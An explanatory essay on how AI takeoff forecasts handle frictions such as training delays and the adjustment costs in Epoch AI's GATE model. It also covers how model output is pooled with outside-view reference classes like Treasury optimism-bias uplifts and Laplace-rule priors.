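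The size of the correction therefore depends partly on how large a forecaster expects the initial speed-up to be. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought model sets this speed-up separately from the returns to research. If it is large, developers have little time to shorten training beforehand, so the correction should be closer to threefold.

### Delays that AI shortens

These calculations assume constant delays, but AI that speeds up research may also speed up training, testing and approval, in which case a fixed τ exaggerates the friction. Shrinking delays can also bring back the singularity, because the proof that rules it out requires delays to stay above some positive minimum. For example, if each generation's training run takes half as long as the last, runs of 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on never total more than six months.

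Cutting a training run from 100 days to 10 takes 3.3 doublings of training efficiency, which developers then cannot use to make the AI more capable. They must also keep the smaller job spread over enough chips. Forethought warns that if they cannot, retraining could slow the intelligence explosion much more than its estimates imply.

Some steps may also have a minimum length. Suppose that g is 200 a year and that AI has cut the delay to 20 days, but the remaining steps must happen in sequence and cannot go faster. The doubling time is then about eight days, compared with 1.3 days without a delay and 37 days with a half-year delay. A forecaster can account for this by separately estimating the part of a delay that AI can shorten and the part that it cannot.

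Developers may also avoid the delay for some kinds of progress. Forethought leaves out gains in the efficiency of running AI and improvements made after the main training run, but thinks they could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) discuss two obstacles to a runaway feedback loop, months-long training and compute-heavy experiments, and find possible workarounds that could still allow one.

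The size of this escape route matters a great deal. If a share p of the gains must wait for training and the rest take effect at once, the growth rate solves

s = g × (1 − p + p × e^(−sτ))

With g = 20 and a half-year delay, the growth rate is 3.49 a year if every gain has to wait, about 4.2 if a tenth of the gains take effect at once, and just over 10 if half do. If p is the share of gains that must wait, the growth rate cannot fall below g × (1 − p), however long the delay. For a fast loop, a forecaster may therefore learn more from estimating how much progress depends on new training runs than from refining the estimate of how long a run takes.

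Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless training runs become shorter beforehand or the gains that need no retraining are large. In his 2023 summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson named multi-month training runs and expensive experiments as possible limits, but still expected AI to go from matching human professionals to superintelligence in less than a year. The two estimates use different endpoints, but both account for training time and still allow a transition of about a year.

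### Matching the correction to the friction

| Friction | Suitable correction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Delay inside the loop | An AI must finish training before it can help with research |
| Review before public release | Fixed delay outside the loop | Researchers can use the AI while they wait |
| Review before internal use | Delay inside the loop | Work on the next generation has to wait |
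| Chip factory lead times | Delay inside the hardware loop | Better chips must go into production before they can run more AI |
| Hiring | Slower growth rate | Firms can find and train only so many people a year |
| Scarce compute for experiments | Stretch factor that rises over time | More AI researchers share the same chips |
| Making training data that surpasses human work | Slower growth rate | Developers can no longer extract the quality from human examples |

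A deliberate pause does not fit in the table because its length depends on a political or commercial decision. Forecasters usually handle it with separate scenarios.

Chip factories slow the feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, which then run more AI. The Full Takeoff Model includes a hardware delay for the time manufacturers sometimes need to upgrade or build a factory. This delay has no effect in a model of software progress on a fixed stock of chips.

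The Full Takeoff Model also adds each year's chips to an existing stock, which softens the effect of a better design. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and makes 50 more each year. A chip that is twice as fast raises yearly production to 100. After a year, the stock is 200 units, a third more than the 150 it would have reached with the old chip.

The model has a further lag because it calculates hardware progress from cumulative research spending, which responds slowly when annual spending speeds up. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles computing power per dollar about five times. He expects annual spending to start growing about 17% a year once investors recognise AI's potential. If cumulative spending also grew at 17%, computing power per dollar would double every 0.8 years. But cumulative spending has been growing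 at only about 5% a year, and according to Open Philanthropy, faster annual spending lifts that rate above 10% only after about eight years. At first, computing power per dollar doubles only about every three years. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* adds that the lag is longer if researchers duplicate one another's work. A forecaster who added a delay because new hardware research takes years to pay off would be counting this lag twice.

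A shortage of data may slow the loop without stopping it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* identifies the hardest case as the period after AI surpasses people, when developers can no longer improve their data by hiring experts or copying human-built software. AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion, but notes that developers can already get better-than-human data from reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success. Forethought also considers the objection that AI needs millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Collecting them would greatly delay automating the whole economy, but it would cause a much smaller delay for a loop that needs only the skills of AI researchers.

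A fixed delay is a poor model of hiring and chip production, because an expanding company gets new staff and chips gradually, not all at once after a set wait. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of someone who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI chips in the early 2020s, when Nvidia's yearly revenue from data centres was about $10 billion. Chipmakers could not have supplied that many. Someone who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI researchers would have had to wait while the field attracted and trained good people. Paying more would have brought some of the supply forward, but with diminishing returns. A stretch factor captures the slower growth but ignores the effect of paying more. Economists usually represent that effect with an adjustment cost that rises more than proportionally with the speed of expansion.

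## Adjustment costs inside the model: Epoch's GATE

In GATE, Epoch AI puts an adjustment cost on the growth of computing power. The modeller writes an equation for how this cost rises with the speed of expansion, then finds the investment plan that is best for the investor. The investor in the model therefore has to decide how much speed is worth paying for, and expands faster when the expected reward is larger. A fixed delay or a stretch factor also changes when things happen in a takeoff model, but nobody in the model responds to it.

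### The planner's choices

GATE's single planner divides each year's world output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also divides computing power between training AI and running it. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, running more copies gets more of those tasks done, and the extra output pays for more hardware and research.

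By default, the *GATE* paper sets the requirement for full automation at 10^36.5 FLOP of effective training compute, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest run at the start of 2025. AI can do 10% of tasks until effective compute reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each tenfold increase after that automates roughly another 15% of tasks. Extra compute at runtime can substitute for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute.

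Several frictions apply even at the default settings. Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year. Research yields less as hardware and software approach their limits, and waste heat caps the world's total computing. As in Davidson's model, output is held back by the tasks that people still do. Adjustment costs add to these frictions.

### The cost of expanding quickly

The cost of new compute in GATE is

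I_Q = Q/(χ × a_Q × H) × [(1 + a_Q × I_q × H/Q)^χ − 1]

| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| I_Q | What the planner spends on new compute in a year | The planner chooses it |
| I_q | What the same compute would cost without the friction | Follows from I_Q |
| Q | The existing stock of compute, in FLOP per year | 10^28 at the start |
| H | FLOP per year that a dollar buys without the friction | 10^18 at the start |
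| a_Q | Adjustment timescale, in years | 2 |
| χ | How steeply costs rise with speed | 4 |

The term I_q × H/Q is new compute as a share of the existing stock. When it is tiny, I_Q almost equals I_q and the friction nearly disappears.

Suppose the existing stock would cost $100 billion to replace at the price without friction, and the planner wants to add $50 billion worth in a year. The share is 0.5, so the bracket is 2^4 − 1 = 15, and the planner pays 100/8 × 15 = $187.5 billion. Buying $25 billion worth in each of two years would cost about half as much, roughly $95 billion in total, ignoring wear.

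| New compute in a year, as a share of the stock | Growth of the stock after wear | Average cost, as a multiple of the price without friction | Cost of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 70% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 170% | 39 | 125 |

The planner keeps buying compute until the last unit costs as much as it is worth. If compute is worth eight times its frictionless price, the planner adds 50% of the stock a year. If it is worth 64 times that price, the planner adds 150%. An eightfold rise in the value of compute therefore triples the rate of expansion, whereas a stretch factor would slow both cases by the same proportion. The formula also applies the expansion cost to replacing old chips, so keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the basic price.

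Epoch AI justifies the steep cost by arguing that making many chips quickly greatly raises the cost of each additional chip. The two-year timescale is based on 635 chip factory projects between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. The exponent of 4 is a judgement. Economists often use 2 for ordinary capital, as GATE does, but Epoch AI reasoned that the supply chain for AI chips is harder to expand.

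The default cost curve looks too steep given recent chip growth and prices. By Cunningham and colleagues' figure, the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. With 30% wear, that requires adding compute at a rate of about 150% of the stock a year, and the formula puts the average cost at about 21 times the frictionless price. But Epoch AI based the frictionless price on what Nvidia's H100 chip sold for during the same boom, so buyers were paying close to that price. Chipmakers may have kept up by moving capacity from other products. This will get harder as AI chips take a larger share of the industry, so the steep curve may fit future growth better than past growth.

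Users who change the settings should rely on the equation rather than the description in the paper's parameter tables. For a timescale of one year, an exponent of 2, and spending equal to the cost of the whole stock, the tables put the loss to adjustment costs at around 70%. The equation gives 27%, so the tables probably report the share that gets through as the share lost. Anyone who chose a timescale from the description would make the friction too weak.

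GATE has no adjustment cost for research spending, but it does allow for scarce researchers. Data from computer chess suggest that doubling research labour speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 32%. Epoch AI multiplied this exponent by 0.35 because research labour grows less than proportionally with spending, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. A forecaster who slowed GATE's software progress further to allow for hiring would count that friction twice.

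### Three optional additions

GATE's users can switch on three further frictions. All of them are off by default.

The R&D wedge accounts for the benefits of research that companies cannot keep. A company that finds a better algorithm gains only part of its value, because competitors learn from it. A planner who runs the whole economy gains all of it and therefore invests more than companies would. The wedge divides the planner's estimate of the returns to research by a chosen number, which is 8 by default and can range from 2 to 20. GATE finds the best investment plan under this underestimate, holds the planner to it, and calculates what happens under the true returns. The planner never revises the estimate, even though research turns out better than expected every year.

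The investor uncertainty add-on gives the planner several theories about how far automation can go. The theories make the same predictions at first, but in some of them automation stops permanently at a certain share of tasks. The planner assigns each theory a probability and drops a theory once AI automates more tasks than it allows. The planner invests more cautiously because heavy early investment would lose money if automation stopped. In the simulation, AI always automates every task eventually, so the add-on models the effect of investors' fear of a stall but not a stall itself.

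The third addition prevents workers from changing tasks. By default, people whose work AI takes over move at once to the remaining tasks, which eases the bottleneck there. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks in unlimited quantity, in an economy that previously had no automation. At GATE's default bottleneck strength, the effective supply of labour rises 5.8-fold if everyone moves and 2.9-fold if nobody does. With 90% of tasks automated, the increases are about 345-fold and 35-fold. The real outcome must lie between these extremes, but Epoch AI left out intermediate cases because the planner would have to decide where to send workers while also guessing which tasks AI will take over next.

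### Default results and results with the additions

In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, reported how GATE behaves with and without the additions. Both worked on the model. At the default settings, world output grows 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but explosive growth (more than 30% a year) requires automating roughly 50% to 70%.

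They then switched on all three additions together, setting the wedge at 10 and giving the planner a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. When AI had automated 40% of tasks, the economy still grew 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak. Growth in the default model exceeds 20% before that stage, so the additions cut growth there by at least two-fifths. Explosive growth still arrived around full automation. Once automation passes 30%, the planner knows that it will not stop there, so investor uncertainty affects the 12% figure only through the investment that the planner held back earlier.

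The additions had a similar effect on investment. In the default run, the planner starts by spending 24% of world output on AI, which amounts to $25 trillion in 2025. Adding the wedge alone barely changes this share, perhaps because the wedge applies to research and not to buying hardware. Adding investor uncertainty as well lowers it to about 15%. That is still far above actual spending. When Epoch AI launched *GATE* in March 2025, it described 10% of world output as about 50 times what the world was then spending on compute.

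The adjustment cost doesn't restrain the planner's spending because full automation is worth so much. According to Potlogea and Ho, the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would give AI much of that. The planner is therefore willing to pay enormous prices for speed, which the formula allows. At GATE's starting values, the existing stock of compute would cost only about $10 billion at the frictionless price. Spending $200 billion in the first year would add 1.3 times that stock. Spending $11 trillion, a tenth of world output, would add 4.3 times that stock, which is about 3.4 times as much compute for 55 times the money. The friction slows the growth of computing power, but it also makes the planner's spending look absurd.

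Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of GATE's developers, reached a similar conclusion in an earlier review of the arguments, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They found that predictions of explosive growth held up at realistic parameter values whether or not the models included delays to investment.

Potlogea and Ho concluded that large accelerations in growth happen more easily than they had thought, and that the world may be investing too little in AI. They are not sure why actual investment is so much lower than the model's. Investors may expect regulation, heavy taxes on AI profits or expensive robots, or they may be slow to believe in change. They may also know something that GATE gets wrong. This last possibility weakens the case that the world is underinvesting, because the investment gap is equally good evidence against the model.

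### Tuning frictions to a desired answer

Potlogea and Ho left the added bottlenecks off by default. They explained that if they kept adding bottlenecks until growth in 2027 fell to a figure they believed, they might be forcing the model to produce an outcome they already wanted.

If a forecaster believes that growth in 2027 will be 4% and strengthens the frictions until GATE produces 4%, the result adds no information about 2027. The tuned model is useful for predicting something else, such as growth in 2035, only if the forecaster strengthened the friction that is really holding growth back, and matching one number cannot show which friction that is.

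With GATE's default adjustment cost, adding compute equal to the existing stock in a year costs ten times the frictionless price. An exponent of 2 with a timescale of 18 years gives exactly the same cost at that speed, so a forecaster who had only seen the industry expand that fast could not tell the two versions apart. If the industry then expanded three times as fast, the cost would be 100 times the frictionless price under the default version but only 28 times under the other.

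GATE's default adjustment cost is already steeper than the recent growth of the chip stock suggests, so whatever makes the model too fast is probably somewhere else. Making the cost even steeper would bring growth down, but it would hide the mistake and give the wrong answer to any question about chips.

The settings of the three additions are also easy to tune, because little evidence constrains them. The paper calls the size of the R&D wedge highly uncertain and suggests no default probabilities for investors' beliefs. A forecaster can reduce the temptation to tune the settings by choosing each one from evidence about that friction before running the model, then publishing the result whatever it is. If the result is still implausible, correcting it outside the model is more honest, because readers can see the size of the correction.

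### Reviews from two directions

Epoch AI published reviews of GATE by the economist Ben Golub and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Their objections would mostly push the results in opposite directions.

In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub praises the model for taking physical limits and bottlenecks seriously. His main criticism is that the model uses a single constant for how far human and AI work depend on each other, while he expects this relationship to change as AI improves. AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff, making them more valuable, might later supervise or replace them. He thinks such a change might overturn many of the model's qualitative predictions.

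He also called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked Epoch AI to explain its choice of formula, though he thought that writing down any formula gave people something to argue about. He described a study of investment wedges as the "lowest-hanging fruit" for further research, and pointed out that wedges can raise investment as well as lower it. Companies in a winner-take-all race may spend too much on research to secure a monopoly. If so, GATE's wedge has the wrong sign, because it can only reduce research, and the model leaves out a factor that increases it.

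In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt objects to how GATE handles AI that is better than people. He wrote that the model makes "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring superhuman speed and quality, though he had spent about three hours on the review and was unsure how the model handled several points. GATE's optimistic preset, based on 95th-percentile parameter values, gave a much slower takeoff than his own median forecast.

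One of his questions, whether AI could change how fast people build chip factories, bears directly on the adjustment cost. GATE's timescale and exponent stay the same however capable AI becomes. If AI halved the timescale to one year, adding compute equal to the existing stock would cost 3.75 times the frictionless price instead of ten times. A friction that AI can reduce would slow the early part of a takeoff much more than the end.

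Other readers have also been divided. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* expressed disbelief at the 23% figure. Potlogea and Ho report that sceptics criticise the model for leaving out the time new technology takes to spread, the robots that AI needs for physical work, and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers think GATE is much too conservative because it rules out a software intelligence explosion. Research in GATE depends on spending, which cannot grow much faster than output. According to Potlogea and Ho, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than about 1,000%. The model also omits productivity growth from AI research in other fields.

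Potlogea and Ho treat criticism from both sides as one reason to take GATE seriously and to avoid strong confidence in either direction. But the two groups of critics mostly address different things. Slow adoption and scarce robots would delay economic growth, while a software explosion would speed up capabilities progress. Both groups could be right, in which case GATE would predict growth that is too fast and capabilities progress that is too slow, and no single adjustment would fix both errors.

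### What explicit frictions add and leave out

Writing a friction as an equation lets other people check it. They can see that the timescale is based on data and the exponent isn't, work out what the formula implies for the recent growth of chips, or replace the formula with a better one. They couldn't do any of this with an unexplained judgement that takeoff will be 30% slower.

Frictions written as equations can also affect one another. A steep adjustment cost encourages the planner to start early and spread out the expansion, but investor uncertainty makes an early start risky. Together they could delay investment by more than the sum of their separate effects, which a forecaster who applied one multiplier for each friction would miss.

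However, the planner responds only to the frictions in the equations. Besides training data, GATE leaves out political opposition and any separate constraint on electricity, which Epoch AI lists as future work. It also assumes that developers add to the largest training run continuously, so it omits the delay between generations of AI that a delay equation would capture. And because it has one planner instead of competing companies, it cannot show whether a race would speed up investment or market power would slow it.

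Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts, not Epoch's own predictions. It recommends using them to study broad patterns and warns that the method for finding the best plan can fail at some settings. Users can test for this by changing a setting slightly and seeing whether the results jump.

Epoch AI said in 2025 that it would update GATE regularly, but it does not appear to have released a revised version in 2026. An April 2026 survey, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still cites the 2025 paper and describes GATE as combining AI capabilities with economic diffusion and deployment timelines. However, GATE has no diffusion process. Once AI can do a task and the computing power is available, the planner can use it immediately. A forecaster who trusted the survey's description would assume that GATE's growth figures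 already allow for slow adoption, and so would not correct them for it.

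## Mixing the model with outside-view reference classes

Adding delays and adjustment costs to a takeoff model corrects only for frictions that somebody has thought of. Past cases can help with the others, because their outcomes reflect everything that slowed them down, including things nobody anticipated. An outside view starts from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate, which is how often the outcome in question happened. A takeoff model gives an inside view, because it works from the details of the present case.

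To mix the two, a forecaster states a yes-or-no question, chooses a reference class, works out its base rate, decides how much weight the model deserves, and pools the two probabilities. Suppose the question is whether a takeoff will take less than five years. The model gives 60%, the reference class gives 5%, and the forecaster puts a weight w of 0.7 on the model. Linear pooling averages the probabilities:

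P = w × p_model + (1 − w) × p_class = 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 43.5%

Log-odds pooling averages the logarithms of the odds:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = w × ln(p_model/(1 − p_model)) + (1 − w) × ln(p_class/(1 − p_class))

The odds are 1.5 to 1 in the model and 1 to 19 in the reference class. With a weight of 0.7 on the model and 0.3 on the class, the pooled odds are 1.5^0.7 × (1/19)^0.3, or about 0.55 to 1, a probability of about 35%. To mix whole distributions, the forecaster repeats the calculation for every length of takeoff.

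### When each formula is defensible

Linear pooling follows from the rules of probability if w is the chance that the model's assumptions hold. The formula adds the probability that the model is right and takeoff is fast to the probability that the model is wrong and takeoff is fast. Strictly, p_class should be the probability of a fast takeoff given that the model is wrong. A base rate is an imperfect substitute, since a model can be wrong because it omits accelerants as well as frictions.

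Linear pooling is usually better than log-odds pooling for mixing a takeoff model with a base rate. Log-odds pooling suits complete forecasts by people who have different information and have each accounted for everything they know, and a model's conditional output is not that kind of forecast.

The two formulas differ most when the base rate is close to zero.

| Base rate | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
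|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 47% |
| 5% | 43.5% | 35% |
| 0.5% | 42% | 21% |
| 0% | 42% | 0% |

If the event never happened in the reference class, log-odds pooling gives a probability of zero whatever the model estimates. Linear pooling never gives less than 42% here, even with a base rate of zero, so the result is nearly the same whether the event is rare or almost unheard of.

### Scaling an estimate by past overruns

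Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, and later the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, used reference classes differently. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* reports that planners usually estimate costs from their own organisation's experience and expectations, and that most projects planned this way overrun. To correct for this, reference class forecasting scales the planner's estimate by the overrun in similar past projects, so the base rate is a ratio of outcomes to forecasts and the planner does not choose a weight.

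*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) groups transport projects with a similar risk of overrunning and uses completed projects to build a probability distribution of overruns for each group. The British government applies the same idea to public spending in general. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* lists percentages, called uplifts, to add to estimates. The uplifts come from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald.

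| Type of project | Uplift to duration | Uplift to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1% to 4% | 2% to 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% to 39% | 4% to 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% to 20% | 3% to 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% to 25% | 6% to 66% |
| Equipment and development | 10% to 54% | 10% to 200% |

The upper figures are average past overruns for projects at the outline stage of planning, not worst cases. Planners start with the upper figure and reduce it as they deal with the causes of overruns, ideally reaching the lower figure before they sign a contract. In the guidance's example, planners expect a specialist hospital to take 28 months to build. The 39% uplift raises the estimate to about 39 months. Steps such as hiring an experienced contractor and reusing a proven design reduce the uplift to about 30% and the estimate to about 36 months.

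HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells public bodies to calculate uplifts from their own past forecasting errors and to use the generic figures only if they have no such record. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) adds 66% to a £100 million civil engineering project, for a total of £166 million. The planners then find a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The uplift falls from £66 million to £36 million, and the total, including the £10 million, becomes £146 million.

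There is some evidence that uplifts work. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that costs averaged only 7% above estimates that included uplifts and contingencies. But the right uplift depends on who made the forecast. *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026) found little optimism bias in the banks' estimates, whereas earlier studies had found a good deal in national governments' estimates.

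The closest match to AI research in the Treasury's table is equipment and development, which includes software and leading-edge projects. Its 54% uplift would turn a three-year takeoff into one of about 4.6 years. The uplift is based on how far ordinary projects overran their planners' schedules, and no such record exists for takeoff forecasts. Planners also tend to underestimate how long projects will take, while critics disagree about whether a model like GATE is too fast or too slow.

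### A prior for technologies that do not exist yet

Before the Full Takeoff Model, Tom Davidson wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) for Open Philanthropy. He used almost no information about AI itself to estimate when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task. He treated AI research as a series of trials that had all failed so far, and started from Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of success from a record of successes and failures.

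Let p be the probability that the very first trial succeeds, and let n be the number of failures so far. In a simple version of the framework, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(1/p + n + m − 1)

The usual start date is 1956, when AI became a research field. Counting each year as a trial gives 64 failures by 2020 and 16 more trials by 2036. Laplace's rule sets p, the chance of success on the first trial, at 1/2, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson considered 1/2 far too high for a very ambitious technology. With p at 1/100 the chance of AGI by 2036 is 9%, and with p at 1/1,000 it is 1.5%. His central estimate was about 8%, and other plausible choices gave 1% to 18%.

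The yearly version handles the passage of time strangely. By 2026, with 70 failures and ten trials left, its 9% estimate has fallen to under 6%, because the formula counts six more failures and leaves out everything AI learned to do in those years. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a certain amount of research labour or compute, so that growing investment adds trials faster, but this still counts only success or failure as evidence.

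One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the report, argued that AGI has no clear first trial and so no sensible value of p. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in the class, such as mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. Anyone who thinks 8% is much too high for mind reading by 2036 has reason to lower the figure for AGI or explain why AGI belongs in a different class.

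### How Epoch AI weighted inside and outside views

Epoch AI combined Davidson's prior with other forecasts in a review of when transformative AI or AGI might arrive. Most of the forecasts dated from 2022 or earlier, so the review is now more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to dates. It covers when such AI arrives, not how long a takeoff lasts, but the procedure would be the same.

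Eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate, and Epoch AI averaged their answers to get the weights.

| Model | View | AGI or transformative AI by 2050 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Inside | 47% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Outside | 11% | 0.28 |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | Outside | 8% | 0.16 |
| Rate of important AI discoveries | Outside | 8% | 0.03 |
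| Emulation of a human brain | Inside | 25% | 0.03 |

Pooling the models linearly gave a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089. Bio Anchors alone gave 47% and a median of 2052, so putting almost half the weight on outside views moved the median 37 years later.

Epoch AI separately pooled judgement-based forecasts, using the log-odds formula. The forecasts came from a survey of AI researchers, the prediction platform Metaculus, the forecasting group Samotsvety, and two people who had studied the question, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. Pooling them gave a 57% chance by 2050 and a median of 2045. Epoch AI thought most of these forecasters relied on recent progress in AI and gave little weight to outside-view models.

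Keeping the groups apart also avoided counting evidence twice. Cotra wrote Bio Anchors and derived her personal forecast from the same model, so pooling everything would have given that model extra weight.

Epoch AI warned that its combined dates were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method. In the published figures for 2050, however, the weights matter more. Averaging the five probabilities directly gives 29%, slightly more than the 27% from the curves that Epoch AI fitted, and log-odds pooling gives 24%. Using individual staff members' weights instead of the average weights gives between 16% and 41%. The pooling method could still matter a great deal for the far tail, where some of the models put arrival centuries away.

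### Probabilities for each objection

Erdil and Besiroglu used reference classes in *Explosive growth from AI automation* without pooling them. They asked whether AI that could do most or all work would lead to growth above 30% a year, and estimated how likely each of nine objections was to prevent it. They use "unlikely" to mean 10% to 33% and "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 10%.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
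|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely |
| Shortages of land, energy or capital | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Unlikely |
| Difficulty making AI do what people want | Unlikely |
| Official statistics missing the growth | Unlikely |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| Preference for goods made by people | Very unlikely |
| Past technologies not accelerating growth | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely |

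For the second objection, they began with an outside view. Growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and they counted the slowdown that came with slower population growth as one new bottleneck in that span. A version of Laplace's rule then gives a 40% chance, 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5), that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up by another factor of ten.

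They then looked at the inside-view evidence. They estimated that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, with single years near 15%, so the capital stock would have to grow only about twice as fast as it has in the best years on record. On this evidence, they lowered the 40% to "unlikely". If the final figure was 20%, the evidence must have been about 2.7 times as likely without the bottleneck as with it. Updating a base rate this way has an advantage over pooling, since a critic can dispute the strength of each piece of evidence instead of a single weight.

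The nine probabilities give an overall answer only if the forecaster also decides how much the objections overlap. Suppose each "unlikely" objection has a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth, each "very unlikely" one has a 5% chance, and growth explodes if none of them applies. If the objections are independent, the chance of explosive growth is about 27%. If they overlap completely, so that the weaker ones apply only when the strongest does, it is 80%.

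Erdil and Besiroglu expected a good deal of overlap. Powerful AI would help people get around many bottlenecks at once, and AI with less economic value would give governments less reason to permit it and investors less reason to fund it. They put the overall chance at "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%) and called anything below 20% unreasonably low. Davidson's 2021 report on AI and growth for Open Philanthropy had tentatively given 30% for this century. Both estimates assume that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

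### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster who wants a low probability can usually find a reference class that gives one. Suppose the question is whether AI will speed up economic growth tenfold. Electricity, computers, cars and aeroplanes changed how people live, but none raised growth per person in the leading economies above its usual rate of about 2% a year. Laplace's rule gives the next technology a 1 in 6 chance after those four failures, or 1 in 22 if the forecaster lists 20 such technologies. But growth has accelerated before, and the bottleneck calculation above leaves a 60% chance of a further tenfold acceleration.

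| Reference class | Base rate | Linear pool with a 60% model, weight 0.7 | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 general-purpose technologies | 4.5% | 43% | 35% |
| Four general-purpose technologies | 17% | 47% | 45% |
| Past growth accelerations | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Software products would be a third reference class, but they provide a typical overrun rather than a probability of faster growth, so they fit the Treasury's method better than pooling.

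Choosing a reference class is no easier for a single friction, such as regulation. Regulation held back nuclear power, a valuable technology, for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu preferred to compare AI with nuclear weapons, because both offer a military advantage, and arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They also cite British laws that, from the 1780s to the 1840s, banned exports of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually gave up. A forecaster who compared AI with nuclear power would expect much more friction from regulation than one who compared it with industrial machinery.

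One safeguard is to write down the rule for including cases before calculating any base rate. Another is to publish the result for each reference class that a reasonable critic might pick. If the results differ as much as those in the table, the forecaster can also weight the classes, though choosing the weights requires further judgement.

### Choosing the weight

No takeoff has happened yet, so forecasters cannot estimate the weight from a model's track record. In the opening example, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the linear pool from 32.5% to 54.5% and the log-odds pool from 22% to 52%.

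The Green Book recommends calculating the switching value, which is the value of an uncertain quantity at which a decision changes. Suppose a government would prepare for a fast takeoff if its probability were above 25%. With linear pooling, the probability exceeds 25% if the model's weight is above 0.36. With log-odds pooling, the weight must be above 0.55. Officials who agree that the weight should be at least 0.6 can therefore decide to prepare without agreeing on the exact weight or the pooling formula.

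### Frictions already in the base rate

The base rate already includes the frictions that affected past cases, which creates a risk of double counting. Suppose a forecaster gives the model a weight of only 0.7, partly because it ignores slow adoption, and then adds slow adoption to the model, lowering its probability from 60% to 45%. Keeping the weight at 0.7 gives a linear pool of 33%, but the weight should rise because the model has improved. A weight of 0.8 gives 37%. Adding an adoption delay after pooling would also double count, since the reference class already contains it.

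The same problem affects uplifts. A forecaster who has added half a year for training runs to a three-year takeoff should not also apply the full 54%. That uplift amounts to 1.6 years and already includes training delays, so only about 1.1 years remain to be added.

The Treasury's rule seems to count some risks twice. It reduces the uplift for risks that planners have prevented but adds the value of identified risks that remain. If the planners in its example had found the £30 million risk but not prevented it, the rule would give an allowance of £66 million plus £30 million. Past overruns presumably came from risks like this one, so the £66 million should already cover some or all of the £30 million.

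Reducing an uplift too readily causes the opposite error. A post on the LSE blog criticised the planners of HS2, a British high-speed railway, for starting with the highest uplift and cutting it as they mapped out each risk. It argued that optimism returns when planners use their own mitigation plans to cancel the correction. The Treasury's guidance asks for clear evidence, preferably checked by outsiders, before anyone lowers an uplift. For a takeoff forecast, this means reducing the uplift for a friction only if the model already includes that friction, using a number with some support.

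### If AI has no precedent

Some people think that advanced AI belongs in no past reference class, and Erdil and Besiroglu make the strongest argument for this. Firms can reinvest their output to get more machines or energy, but not more workers. AI that replaces workers would remove that limit, and almost every standard growth model then allows a large acceleration. Electricity and computers did not remove the limit, so their record provides little evidence about AI.

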